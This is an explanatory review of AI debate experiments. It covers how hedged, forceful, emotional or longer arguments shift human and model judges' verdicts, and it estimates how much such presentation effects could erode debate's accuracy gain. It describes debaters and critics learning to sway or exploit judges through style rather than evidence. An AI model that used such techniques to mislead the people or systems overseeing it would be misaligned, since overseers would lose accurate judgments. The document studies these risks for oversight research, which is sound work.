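| Llama 3 70B | 88.5 | 72.0 | 95.5 | 87.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3 | 58.0 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 46.8 | 94.1 | 78.9 |

Hedging only the right answer lowered accuracy by 5 to 30 points. Hedging both answers had little effect, so most of the harm comes from one side sounding less sure than the other.

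Judges that were less accurate to begin with lost more points, partly because more of their decisions were close. Converting the losses to log-odds gives a narrower range, from about 0.6 for GPT-4o to 1.3 for Llama 3 8B. The weaker judges were still more sensitive to hedging, but by a factor of about two instead of six.

Hedging had a larger effect when the judge did not have to choose between one right and one wrong answer. In a separate test, where the two answers could both be right or both be wrong, Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. Hedging GPT-4o's answers lowered this share by about 36 points, to 22.8%. When exactly one answer was right, hedging lowered the same judge's accuracy by only 16.5 points. Preferences between acceptable answers exaggerate the effect on accuracy, as they do for length and formatting.

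All five judges date from 2024 or earlier. The larger ones were generally less sensitive, but GPT-4o was much more sensitive than GPT-4 Turbo in the first task, so newer judges aren't necessarily immune. Changing the judges' instructions reduced this sensitivity but didn't eliminate it.

### Forceful and emotional tone

EMBER also tests forceful wording, such as "very confidently". Adding it only to the wrong answer raised accuracy for all five judges, by between 1.0 and 7.1 points, while adding it only to the right answer lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 9.6 points. These judges preferred plain statements to forceful ones, and forceful ones to hedged ones.

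A debater who insists that there is no serious doubt may therefore do slightly worse with such a judge than one who just states the case. But the added phrases were often awkward, as in the claim that five seconds is "very confidently" the same as 5,000 milliseconds. A skilled debater could sound sure without such phrases.

Ye and colleagues tested emotional tone the same way they tested length, using the same 500 questions. In their example, they turn a claim about which of two decimals is larger into a lament about the cruelty of reality.

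This test has limited relevance to debate. Its flip rate is only an upper limit on lost accuracy. Few debaters would make an emotional appeal about a number, and an appeal to sympathy might work much better on a question about medicine or war. Rahman's debates don't resolve this either, because emotional appeals were rare in them.

### Why training may detach confidence from truth

A model's confident wording is some evidence that its answer is right. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models from 2023 to express their certainty on four-option questions, 53% of the confident answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. But the models used confident phrases more often than they hedged, even though nearly half of their confident answers were wrong.

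Training on human feedback seems to discourage hedging. Zhou and colleagues gave a reward model questions about capitals, each followed by the opening phrase of a reply but no answer. The model's average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for confident ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. In the human ratings used to train such models, people also chose hedged texts slightly less often than plain or confident ones, although those texts differed in other ways too.

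Debate could add to the pressure. Sun's models reported confidence in answers they had chosen, whereas a debater has to defend whichever answer it is given. If hedging loses votes, training will discourage it on both sides, even when a debater has good reason to be unsure. If both debaters then sound equally certain, the judge loses a potentially useful cue. The greater risk is that only the debater with the right answer admits uncertainty. In EMBER, even the most accurate judge scored 5 points lower under that pattern.

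## What happens when one side of a debate is presented differently?

In an experiment that Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, human judges chose a debater about 9 percentage points more often when it used one of four persuasive techniques. The debates had known answers, and the techniques appeared equally often on the right and wrong sides. But some techniques added arguments as well as changing the style, and judges' accuracy was close to chance even when neither side used a technique. Model judges also favored longer arguments in a debate tournament, but that tournament did not keep the evidence equal either.

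### Four mysteries and 68 debates

The debates are about four short detective stories. In one, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a cocktail party. One debater accuses Fiona Duncan, the real thief, who wore the kind of pointed heels that dent carpet. The other accuses Colonel Barrow, an innocent guest in a baggy suit with large pockets. In each story, the false suspect is the innocent character whom visitors to a mystery website suspected most.

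The judge sees only the debate, not the story. It has six turns, with the two sides alternating. Each side recounts some of the facts, then makes its accusation, then answers the other side's case. Language models wrote a plain debate for each story and 16 altered versions, in which one side's accusation and rebuttal use one of these techniques:

- anchoring, where the debater keeps returning to one fact from the opening and measures everything else against it
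- jargon, where it puts ordinary facts into legal or forensic language
- fallacies, where it relies on a faulty form of reasoning, such as misstating the opponent's claim
- verbosity, where it uses more words and adds a second supporting reason

That makes 17 debates per story and 68 in all. Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people through Prolific and excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. Of the 369 who remained, 72 judged a plain debate and 297 judged an altered one. Each person judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for picking the real culprit. The researchers registered their main hypothesis in advance, so they could not have picked it to suit the results.

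### How the shift is calculated

Call the two sides A and B, where A always speaks first. A accuses the real culprit in two of the stories and the innocent suspect in the other two. The analysis gives each judge a number X, which is +1 if side A used a technique, −1 if side B did, and 0 if neither did. It then fits this equation to the verdicts:

log-odds of choosing A = α + β × X

Here α is the general preference for side A, and β is the push towards whichever side used a technique. If the techniques make no difference, β is zero. If they work, β is positive, so A wins more often when A uses one and less often when B does. The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, which give these shares:

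| Who used a technique | X | Log-odds of choosing A | Share choosing A, fitted | Share choosing A, observed | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side A | +1 | 0.814 | 69.3% | 66.9% | 148 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.448 | 61.0% | 70.8% | 72 |
| Side B | −1 | 0.082 | 52.0% | 49.7% | 149 |

The verdict shift is about 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). This is half the gap between the top and bottom fitted shares, because that gap includes both a shift towards A and a shift towards B. A simple count gives the same result, as 174 of the 297 judges who read an altered debate (58.6%) chose the altered side, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

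Nothing in the calculation depends on which side was right, so 8.6 points is a shift in verdicts, not a loss of accuracy.

The equation fits the plain debates poorly. It predicts that 61% of their judges would choose side A, but 71% did. Compared with the plain debates, A did about 4 points worse when it used a technique and 21 points worse when B used one. Taken at face value, the techniques greatly helped B, the second speaker, but didn't help A, and 8.6 is the average of the two effects. This may be a fluke, because there were only four plain debates and only 72 people read one.

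The estimates for the four techniques are close together:

| Technique | Verdict shift (points) | 95% interval | p, before correction for four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | +11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 |
| Anchoring | +9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 |
| Jargon | +7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 |
| Fallacies | +7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 |

None of the four effects is statistically significant, since each is based on only about 75 judges. They also don't differ significantly from one another (p = 0.956), so the experiment is not evidence that verbosity is the most harmful.

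### Style or substance?

Only some of these techniques are strictly presentation features. Jargon is one, because it puts the same facts and reasoning in different words, and anchoring mostly is too. A fallacy, however, is a flaw in the argument itself, which a careful judge could find by thinking about the case.

The verbosity result is the hardest to interpret because the longer version also contains an extra reason, the facts behind it and an explanation of why they matter. One judge found a long-winded case against Colonel Barrow more persuasive because it highlighted his large pockets, which are the additional reason in the researchers' list of reasons to suspect him. This judge was probably responding to the extra evidence. It pointed to the wrong man, but giving it some weight was reasonable.

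The opponent also had no chance to respond to the technique. Liu and colleagues reused the opponent's turns from the plain debate unchanged, so its rebuttal answers the plain case. A live opponent could have objected that its claim had been misstated, or explained that the colonel's coat was in the hall closet. The shift might therefore be smaller in a real exchange, though perhaps not by much, because rebuttal added little for model judges in the experiments by Arnesen and Elasky.

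### Debates chosen because they worked

Before any person saw the debates, six language models judged the plain and altered versions. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if at least one model switched to the side using the technique and none switched away from that side. Otherwise, they generated a new version.

This makes the models' own verdicts a poor measure of the effect. In the published verdicts, the models chose the real culprit 54% of the time in the plain debates, 78% when the right side used a technique and 28% when the wrong side did. Each technique therefore shifted verdicts by about 25 points towards the side using it, but the selection rule alone guarantees a shift of at least 17, because one model in six has to switch. Random changes in verdict also count in the technique's favor, since a switch towards the side using it helps a debate pass and a switch away leads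 to a new draft.

The models still differed widely on the same debates. GPT-5.4 switched in 23 of the 32 debates where the technique supported the side it had first rejected, while Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in only 4. Recent models are therefore not necessarily resistant to the technique.

People played no part in selecting the debates, so their 8.6-point shift doesn't have the same built-in minimum. But it is an average over debates that had already swayed a model, and unscreened jargon might have swayed people less. The figure could instead understate the effect of a debater trained to win, which would try many more drafts and learn from the verdicts of the judge it actually faced.

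### Judges who were close to guessing

Judges chose the real culprit 51% of the time in the plain debates and about as often in the altered ones. The techniques couldn't have changed average accuracy much, because they helped the right side as often as the wrong one. But the 51% accuracy in the plain debates means judges learned almost nothing useful from them.

The experiment had no unaided judges and no consultancy condition, so it is unclear whether debate helped at all. Unlike the experiments by Michael, Khan and Rahman, it provides no measured accuracy gain to compare with the shift. The judges' uncertainty probably also made them easier to sway.

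Judges were right 51% of the time on average, but 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < 0.001). In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker.

The stories themselves could equally explain the difference, because each story always used the same speaking order. The side with the right answer always went first in the stories about the necklace and a missing quarterback, and always second in the stories about a stolen trophy and a missing briefcase. Among the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analyzed, accuracy was 72% for the quarterback, 66% for the necklace, 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase.

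The other evidence is mixed. The six models did no better on the plain debates where the right side spoke first (5 of 12 verdicts correct) than on those where it spoke second (8 of 12), which suggests that the stories in the first group were not simply easier. But Khan and colleagues found that an answer's position made little difference to people judging debates, although their debaters wrote at the same time instead of taking turns. Settling the question would require running the same story in both orders.

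This uncertainty doesn't undermine the 8.6-point estimate, because the techniques appeared about equally often on both sides within each story, so any preference for the first speaker or for one suspect largely cancels out. But the analysis covers only four stories and has no term for differences between them, so the confidence interval probably understates how much the shift would vary on new material.

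### Does it help to notice?

After giving a verdict, judges said whether either side had seemed biased. In the altered debates, the 88 judges who correctly identified the side using a technique had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other 209 (p = 0.014). Noticing a technique may make people discount it, but judges may also have been quicker to call a side biased because they had just rejected it.

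Most people couldn't tell when a technique was present. In the altered debates, 55% reported bias, compared with 49% in the plain ones. Those who correctly identified the side using the technique were about as accurate as the others (52% and 51%). This is unsurprising because that side was telling the truth half the time, so distrusting it would lead to a mistake in half of the debates.

Paying attention to evidence did not obviously protect judges either. The 56 judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence, such as the heel marks, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, but 53 of the 56 had read one of the two easier stories. In the altered debates, judges who relied on physical evidence chose the side using the technique 69% of the time, slightly more often than those who gave other reasons. Confidence was also no guide to accuracy, as judges who rated theirs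 at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

### Longer arguments in a tournament

Khan and colleagues came across the effect of length by accident. To improve their debaters, they had another model criticize each draft. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether they were any better.

Six debaters competed in a tournament on 291 of the study's reading-comprehension questions. Three were versions of Claude 2.1 and three were versions of GPT-4 Turbo, with each model's versions told to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge. Debaters with higher word limits earned higher ratings.

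The ratings use the Elo system, which comes from chess. The gap between two debaters' ratings, E₁ and E₂, predicts how often the first will beat the second:

win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Two debaters with equal ratings should each win 50% of their debates. A gap of 50 points raises the higher-rated debater's expected win rate to 57%, a gap of 100 points raises it to 64%, and a gap of 200 points raises it to 76%. For example, in the main tournament GPT-4 Turbo was rated 141 when it chose the best of 16 drafts, and Claude 2.1 was rated 79 when it chose the best of four. The 62-point gap means GPT-4 Turbo should win 59% of their debates.

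The same formula converts the 58.6% win rate in the detective debates into a gap of about 60 rating points. Using one of Liu's techniques therefore helped a debater about as much with human judges as replacing that version of Claude 2.1 with GPT-4 Turbo did with model judges. The paper's text doesn't give the rating gaps between 100, 200 and 300 words, so the effect of length can't be compared in this way.

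Even with exact gaps, the tournament would not isolate the effect of padding, because a debater with 300 words has room for more quotations and replies as well as more filler. But Khan and colleagues report that their model judges favored longer arguments even when these were of lower quality, which suggests that extra evidence doesn't fully explain the preference. A win rate also doesn't measure how often the longer side was wrong.

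The experiments with people also varied length, but on both sides at once. In one condition all arguments had 80 to 110 words, and in the other 300 to 350. Across all the experiments in which people read finished GPT-4 debates, accuracy stayed between 86% and 92%, so tripling the length of both sides' arguments changed it by 6 points at most. This provides little evidence about what happens when only one side is longer, which is the more worrying case.

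### Persuasion that helped the right side

Model judges in the same study did better when they saw quotations without the arguments, which suggests that misleading reasoning or persuasive wording sometimes swayed them. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments, partly because a debate is easier for people to read than a list of quotations.

Another of their results points the other way. They rated 20 debaters by how often they won, then had each one debate a copy of itself on new questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive.

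A model had chosen many of these debaters' arguments for their persuasiveness, which can reward style as well as evidence. But persuasiveness helped the right side more than the wrong one. If style had mattered more than evidence, the more persuasive debaters should have made the judge less accurate.

The result is limited because much of the difference between debaters came from the underlying model, and a stronger model may simply find better quotations. Choosing among 16 drafts is also much weaker optimization than training, and a word limit kept debaters from winning by writing more.

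People may also respond to different features than models do. Claude 2.1 with four drafts was rated 139 points above GPT-3.5 with 16 drafts, so it would be expected to win 69% of their debates before a model judge. When people judged the two models' debates, the two models had very similar results. So if GPT-4 Turbo prefers long arguments, people may not prefer them to the same degree.

### Forceful falsehoods

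Agarwal and Khanna (2025) tested emotional and confident wording more directly in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One debater explained the correct answer neutrally, while the other defended a false answer in forceful, emotional language and was not allowed to express doubt. A judge read both and chose an answer. The same model filled all three roles, and they ran the test with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each debater had one turn under the same word limit, which ranged from 30 to 300 words.

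Their main measure gives more weight to errors that the judge makes confidently:

weighted error rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

For most models, this rate was lowest when answers were 90 to 120 words long. With longer answers, it rose again for Mistral 7B and stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers leave out detail the judge needs, while long ones give the persuasive side more room to persuade. That is possible, but the rate can also change while the number of errors stays the same. Suppose a judge gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, with a confidence of 0.8 in every verdict. The rate is then 20%. If the judge's confidence in its correct verdicts falls to 0.6, the rate rises to 25% with the same 20 errors.

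The bigger problem is that the false answer was always the forceful one. One question asks for a Spanish football club called "Real" that wears black and white and helped to found the league. The correct answer is Real Union, but the persuasive side exclaims that it is the legendary Real Madrid. A judge that chooses Real Madrid may have been swayed by the enthusiasm, or may just have thought of the more famous club. To separate these explanations, the experiment would need a version in which both answers are presented neutrally and another in which the correct answer is the forceful one. Liu and colleagues' design includes both comparisons. Agarwal and Khanna's results show that small models sometimes accept forceful falsehoods, but not how much the forceful presentation contributes.

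### How debate experiments limit the effect of style

Most debate experiments try to keep presentation equal. Khan and colleagues took the most precautions, and each one deals with a different problem.

To control length, they asked debaters for about 100 words and rejected arguments outside the range of 70 to 150. They generated three candidates for every draft they needed, so that enough would qualify, and shortened overlong arguments when too few did. One side could still write up to about twice as much as the other.

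The judge was told to trust only quotations that the software had marked as verbatim, to discourage invented evidence. Model judges sometimes believed unmarked quotations anyway, so the labels only reduced the problem.

The model judge received each transcript twice, with the answers swapped the second time, to cancel out any preference based on answer order. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes changed its verdict after the swap while remaining more than 98% confident. Liu and colleagues instead used a fixed order within each story, which makes their order effect hard to interpret.

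To match the debaters' skill, Khan and colleagues measured accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model with the same instructions. They advise against telling one copy that its answer is wrong, because it may then give up or write in a way that reveals to the judge which answer is wrong. Agarwal and Khanna gave the true and false sides separate instructions, so their debates lack this safeguard.

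Debaters given the same instructions may still present their cases differently. Khan and colleagues' models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, probably because they had been trained to be honest. The team rewrote its prompts to make this rarer and chose plausible wrong answers that were easier to defend. Any remaining hesitation would have helped the judge, so some of debate's measured accuracy may come from debaters sounding less convincing when they defended wrong answers. Training debaters to win would discourage that hesitation.

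None of these precautions equalizes tone, stated confidence or vocabulary. These three experiments also don't measure the effect of changing only a debater's confidence, emotional tone or formatting. The jargon debates come closest, with an estimated shift of 7.2 points from 75 judges and an interval that includes zero.

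## How can a shift in verdicts be converted into lost accuracy?

A shift in verdicts lowers accuracy only when it favors wrong answers. Calculating the loss requires three numbers: the judge's accuracy (*a*), the verdict shift (*s*), and the share of debates in which the better-presented side is wrong (*q*). Existing experiments give rough values for the first two, but nobody has measured *q* for debaters trained to win. Still, the average shift of 8.6 points in the detective debates could not cancel a 10-point gain from debate at any value of *q*.

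### The basic conversion

Suppose judges would get 80 of 100 debates right if both sides presented their cases equally well. Now one side in each debate gets a presentation advantage that makes judges 10 points more likely to choose it. If that side is wrong in 70 of the debates, judges get 7 fewer of those right. They get 3 more of the other 30 right, so accuracy falls from 80% to 76%.

In general,

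new accuracy = *a* + (1 − *q*)*s* − *qs* = *a* + *s*(1 − 2*q*)

When *q* is 1/2, the gains and losses in accuracy cancel. When *q* is 1, the wrong side always has the advantage and accuracy falls by *s*. If only a third of debates have an imbalance in presentation, the change in accuracy is a third as large.

Debate's gain over a baseline, *G*, disappears when the loss *s*(2*q* − 1) equals *G*. Solving for *q* gives the break-even point:

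*q* = (1 + *G*/*s*)/2

Since *q* cannot exceed 1, a shift smaller than *G* cannot erase the gain. In the table, *G* is 10 points, roughly the gain over assigned consultancy in the experiments with human judges. The shifts come from the detective debates by Liu and colleagues.

| Verdict shift | What it is | Share *q* at which a 10-point gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6 points | Average over all four techniques | None |
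| 11.1 points | Estimate for verbosity alone | About 95% |
| 14.2 points | Top of the 95% interval for the average | About 85% |

So even the larger shifts erase the gain only if the wrong side has the better presentation nearly every time. Erasing it would take a shift of 20 points if *q* is 75% and 50 points if *q* is 60%. At *q* = 75%, a shift of 8.6 points would still lower accuracy by 4.3 points, almost half of the gain.

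### Allowing for how sure the judge is

The basic formula uses the same shift for every judge, which can't be right at the extremes. A judge who is correct 97% of the time cannot improve by 8.6 points.

A better approximation treats presentation as a fixed push in log-odds, the scale that Liu and colleagues used in their own analysis. The conversion has three steps:

1. Find the size of the push. Liu's judges were close to evenly split, so start from 50%. Moving from there to 58.6% takes ln(0.586/0.414), or about 0.35.
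2. Subtract it from the log-odds of a correct verdict. At 88% accuracy these are ln(0.88/0.12), or 1.99, and the push lowers them to about 1.64.
3. Convert back to a percentage. The new accuracy is 1/(1 + e^−1.64), or about 84%.

The advantage that moves an undecided judge by 8.6 points therefore lowers the accuracy of the judge in this example by only about 4 points. The next table repeats the calculation for the debate accuracies that Khan, Michael (with human debaters) and Rahman measured, using the worst case, in which the wrong side always has the advantage.

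| Accuracy before the push | Points lost, 8.6-point shift | Points lost, 11.1-point shift | Points lost, 14.2-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (Khan) | 4.2 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| 84% (Michael) | 5.2 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| 70% (Rahman) | 7.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |

The security of debate's 10-point gain therefore varies across the three experiments. At 88% accuracy, some of the gain remains even after the largest of these shifts, but at 70%, the two larger shifts would eliminate it. At least with judges like these, debates about disputed real-world claims are more vulnerable to presentation effects than debates about a hidden story.

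A push that favors the right and wrong sides equally often (*q* = 1/2) now also lowers accuracy slightly. At 88% accuracy, the same push adds 3.2 points when it favors the right side and removes 4.2 when it favors the wrong one, for an average loss of about half a point.

### What if the push is not constant?

The log-odds version assumes that good presentation sways the judge equally whether the evidence is weak or strong. The losses in the table are too high if judges mainly use style to break ties, and too low if presentation stops them from noticing the evidence. A long argument, for example, might make the judge miss the one sentence that would have settled the question, which would do the most harm in debates the judge would otherwise have got right.

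Results from EMBER, the benchmark of hedged and confident answers, allow a rough check. Hedging shifted Llama 3 70B's verdicts by 1.57 in log-odds when both answers were right or both wrong (from 58.6% to 22.8%), but by only 1.10 when exactly one was right (from 88.5% to 72.0%). The effect was therefore about 30% smaller when exactly one answer was right. If the detective debates overstate the effect by the same proportion, the loss at 88% accuracy is nearer 3 points than 4. This check covers only one model and one kind of wording, and the two tests used different pairs of answers.

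Very different judges can also have the same average accuracy. An average of 88% could mean that every judge has an 88% chance of being right on every question, or that judges are certain and correct in 76% of cases and guess in the other 24%. In the second situation, the push affects only the guesses, so the loss is 24% of 8.6 points, or about 2 points.

The same problem affects the estimate of the push. Liu's judges were right about half the time overall, but their accuracy varied a lot between stories, so many of them were probably not undecided. Suppose presentation could not move half of them. The other half must then have shifted by 17.2 points to produce the average of 8.6. That shift corresponds to a push of 0.72 instead of 0.35. A push of that size would lower the accuracy of judges who all have an 88% chance of being right by almost 10 points.

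The 4-point figure is therefore a middling estimate, and plausible assumptions give anything from about 2 to 10.

### Style that the published figures already include

Published debate accuracies already reflect any style differences between the debaters, so subtracting the whole loss from them can count some of it twice.

Returning to the basic formula, let *s*₀ and *q*₀ describe the presentation differences in the original experiment, and *s*₁ and *q*₁ those expected from future debaters. Then

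change in accuracy = *s*₁(1 − 2*q*₁) − *s*₀(1 − 2*q*₀)

Suppose the original debates had a small imbalance worth 3 points, which favored the wrong side 80% of the time. That imbalance has already lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. If future debaters create a shift of 8.6 points that always favors the wrong side, accuracy falls by a further 6.8 points.

The correction can also go the other way. The models that Khan and colleagues used often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, so their presentation may have favored the right side on balance. If the 3-point imbalance favored the right side 80% of the time, it added 1.8 points to the published accuracy. Debaters who learned to present wrong answers better would remove those 1.8 points as well, so accuracy would fall by 10.4 points in total.

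Neither *s*₀ nor *q*₀ is known for any of these experiments, but *s*₀ is probably small for length, because Khan's team limited debaters to 150 words per argument. In Michael's debates between people, the researchers blamed presentation for errors that lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points. No comparable estimate exists for expressed confidence and tone, which Khan's team did not control.

### Style in the baseline

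If consultants also learn to present wrong answers better, consultancy becomes less accurate too:

new gain = *G* − (loss under debate − loss under consultancy)

An assigned consultant defends the wrong answer in only half of the sessions. If the push is equally strong in both protocols and helps only wrong answers, it affects every debate but only half of the consultancies. The push may well be stronger in consultancy, where no opponent responds. In the basic formula, if it were twice as strong there, it would lower accuracy equally in both protocols, and debate's gain over consultancy would not change.

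We can estimate the net effect from two of the experiments with people. When a human consultant defended the wrong answer, Michael's judges were right 60% of the time. A shift of 0.35 in log-odds toward the wrong answer lowers that to about 51%. Consultants defend the wrong answer in half of the sessions, so consultancy loses 4.3 points of accuracy, while debate loses 5.2. Debate's gain over consultancy shrinks from 10 points to about 9. If we subtracted only debate's loss, the gain would appear to shrink to about 5.

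Rahman's judges were right only 37% of the time when the consultant was wrong. The same presentation effect lowers accuracy by 3.8 points in consultancy and 7.8 in debate, so debate's advantage over consultancy falls from 10 points to about 6. Subtracting only debate's loss would have put the advantage at about 2 points.

Those calculations assume that only advocates for the wrong answer present better. If every advocate becomes more polished, the two debaters' improvements roughly cancel, but a consultant has no opponent to offset its improvement. Judges then agree more often with consultants, both right and wrong. This lowers their overall accuracy, because they are already fairly accurate when the consultant is right and have less room to improve there. With a push of 0.35, consultancy accuracy falls by nearly 3 points in Michael's experiment and nearly 2 in Rahman's, and debate's lead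 grows by the same amount.

How much presentation effects offset debate's accuracy gain also depends on the baseline. Unaided judges lose no accuracy to presentation, so the full loss under debate counts against the gain. In open consultancy, the result depends on how often the adviser is right. On Rahman's figures, a more persuasive adviser makes judges more accurate if it is right more than about two thirds of the time. Extra polish would then help the baseline and reduce debate's relative advantage.

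### Which side gains when debaters are optimized?

Liu and colleagues set *q* at about one half and did not study whether debaters would develop the techniques through training, so their experiment can't show what *q* would be in practice.

There are reasons to expect *q* to differ from one half. Two copies of the same model have the same rhetorical ability, so an imbalance arises only if the model argues differently depending on its side. A debater with little evidence has more reason to rely on style, which would raise *q*, but sounding hesitant when defending a false answer would lower it.

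No experiment has isolated the effect of presentation on accuracy, but several report how accuracy changes as debaters get better at winning. If accuracy rises, the improvement helped the correct side more overall, but the cause could be better evidence rather than better presentation.

#### Selecting the most persuasive drafts

Khan's method of keeping the most persuasive of several drafts is called best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of drafts. Khan and colleagues gave each debater two Elo ratings, one for when it defended the correct answer (*E*_C) and one for when it defended the incorrect answer (*E*_I). When a debater faces a copy of itself, these ratings imply that

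judge accuracy = 1/(1 + 10^((*E*_I − *E*_C)/400))

The 76% accuracy of Khan's model judges in debate corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points for the correct side.

That advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters, which is why they made judges more accurate. They also improved accuracy when the judge was a different model from the one that had selected the drafts, so the pattern was not just a result of choosing drafts to suit a particular judge.

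In consultancy, where greater persuasiveness lowered accuracy, selection helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' original training had already made them good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. The effect calculated above probably also contributed. A more persuasive consultant wins over the judge with both right and wrong answers, and the accuracy lost on wrong answers exceeds the accuracy gained on right ones. Debate would avoid this loss if the opponent improved equally.

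In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, separated the effects of optimizing each participant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every pair. The team could then work out which solution would win under more or less selection, without generating new text. If solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best) by the judge's score, the chance that the best of *n* random draws is the one ranked *r* is

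(*r*/N)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/N)^*n*

With 50 solutions, the chance that the judge's favorite is chosen rises from 2% when *n* = 1 to 18% when *n* = 10, so raising *n* simulates training that increasingly favors whatever the judge prefers.

The main test covered 28 difficult questions. With no critic, selecting the solutions the judge preferred raised accuracy by about 20 points on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of the grid puzzles that Elasky's team used. On programming problems, the same selection lowered accuracy, even though the judge approved of the solutions more often. The judge must have rewarded features that were more common in wrong programming solutions, though these weren't necessarily features of style.

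Adding a critic to the programming problems raised accuracy and largely prevented this decline. A rebuttal from the solver helped further on the programming problems and the puzzles, but lowered accuracy on formal mathematical proofs. Using the critiques that most damaged the solution, rather than ordinary ones, made almost no difference. The benefit seems to come mainly from having a critic at all, at least under this much selection, though the samples were too small to detect a modest benefit from a better critic. Best-of-N sampling also can't test what happens when a model learns a habit that wins across many questions, as it might in training.

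#### Training debaters to win

Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes early work at Anthropic on training debaters with reinforcement learning. The debaters argued over hidden texts in single-turn debates with model judges. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the training did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

Arnesen and colleagues had more success a year later with two-turn debates. They first taught a small model to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. Then they had it write alternative speeches for the same side and trained it to prefer the ones that left the judge more confident in that side when the debate ended. Although the training never used the correct answers, the judge became 4 points more accurate (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants to win produced no such improvement.

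The same judge was used to train the debaters and to measure accuracy, which makes this a useful test. If the debaters had mainly learned to exploit the judge's preferences about presentation, and this had favored wrong answers, the judge's accuracy should have fallen. But the debaters were small models and received only modest training by the standards of a large laboratory.

In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues trained a much stronger model as both solver and critic, on problems like those in a difficult American high-school mathematics competition. The judge was a smaller model that stayed the same throughout, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training the solver directly on the correct answers instead gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the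 gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

The 2-point difference in peak accuracy rests on four training runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. As training continued past the peak, accuracy declined without a critic but stayed near its highest level with one. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training, so avoiding that decline could matter more than the 2-point difference.

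The critic helped most when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge was most accurate when the solver could also rebut the critique, less accurate with the critique alone, and least accurate with neither. With the rebuttal, it was nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been with the critique alone. The judge did worse when it saw two solutions side by side with no critic than when it saw one, so comparing answers did not by itself provide the benefit in this experiment.

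Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment that used a smaller model and easier mathematics problems, and it also made the solver more accurate. In both experiments, unrestrained critics learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge. Kenton's team contained this by limiting critiques to 150 words.

The table compares the results with and without an opponent.

| Experiment | Optimization | Whose accuracy | With an opponent | Without an opponent |
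|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Selecting drafts | Judge | Rises | Falls |
| Arcadia Alignment, programming | Selecting solutions | Solver | Higher than without a critic | Falls |
| Radhakrishnan | Training | Judge | No significant increase | – |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Training | Judge | Rises by 4 points | No increase |
| Kenton and colleagues | Training | Solver | Peaks at 74.7% and stays near it | Peaks at 72.6%, then declines |

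None of these experiments found that making debaters better at winning lowered accuracy overall, which is some evidence against a large *s* combined with a *q* close to 1. This evidence is weaker than the number of rows suggests, because debaters in Khan's and Arnesen's experiments had assigned answers and so could not look for false claims that were especially easy to present well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* notes that, because it also assigned positions, its results describe average cases rather than the worst ones.

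Where a critic always attacks the solver's answer, *q* also depends on how accurate the solver is. If the critic presents its case better in every debate, the better-presented side is wrong whenever the solver is right, so *q* equals the solver's accuracy. With a solver that is right 75% of the time, an 8.6-point shift towards the critic lowers the judge's accuracy by 4.3 points under the basic formula. If training raises the solver's accuracy to 90%, the same shift lowers the judge's accuracy by 6.9 points, so a persuasive critic can do more harm as the solver improves.

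## Can the existing studies tell the two effects apart?

The existing studies are too small to show which effect is larger. Debate improves accuracy by about 10 points over assigned consultancy, and the average verdict shift in the detective debates is 8.6 points. The 95% interval for the difference between the two effects runs from about −10 to +13 points. One experiment could measure both effects on the same questions, but it would need thousands of judgments.

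### How many judgments does a comparison need?

Researchers usually aim for 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, and count an effect as detected when p is below 0.05. To compare two accuracy rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of independent judgments they need in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 is the significance threshold, the number of standard errors from zero that an estimate has to reach. The 0.84 is a safety margin. Without it, the true effect would sit exactly on the threshold, and the estimate would fall below it by chance half the time.

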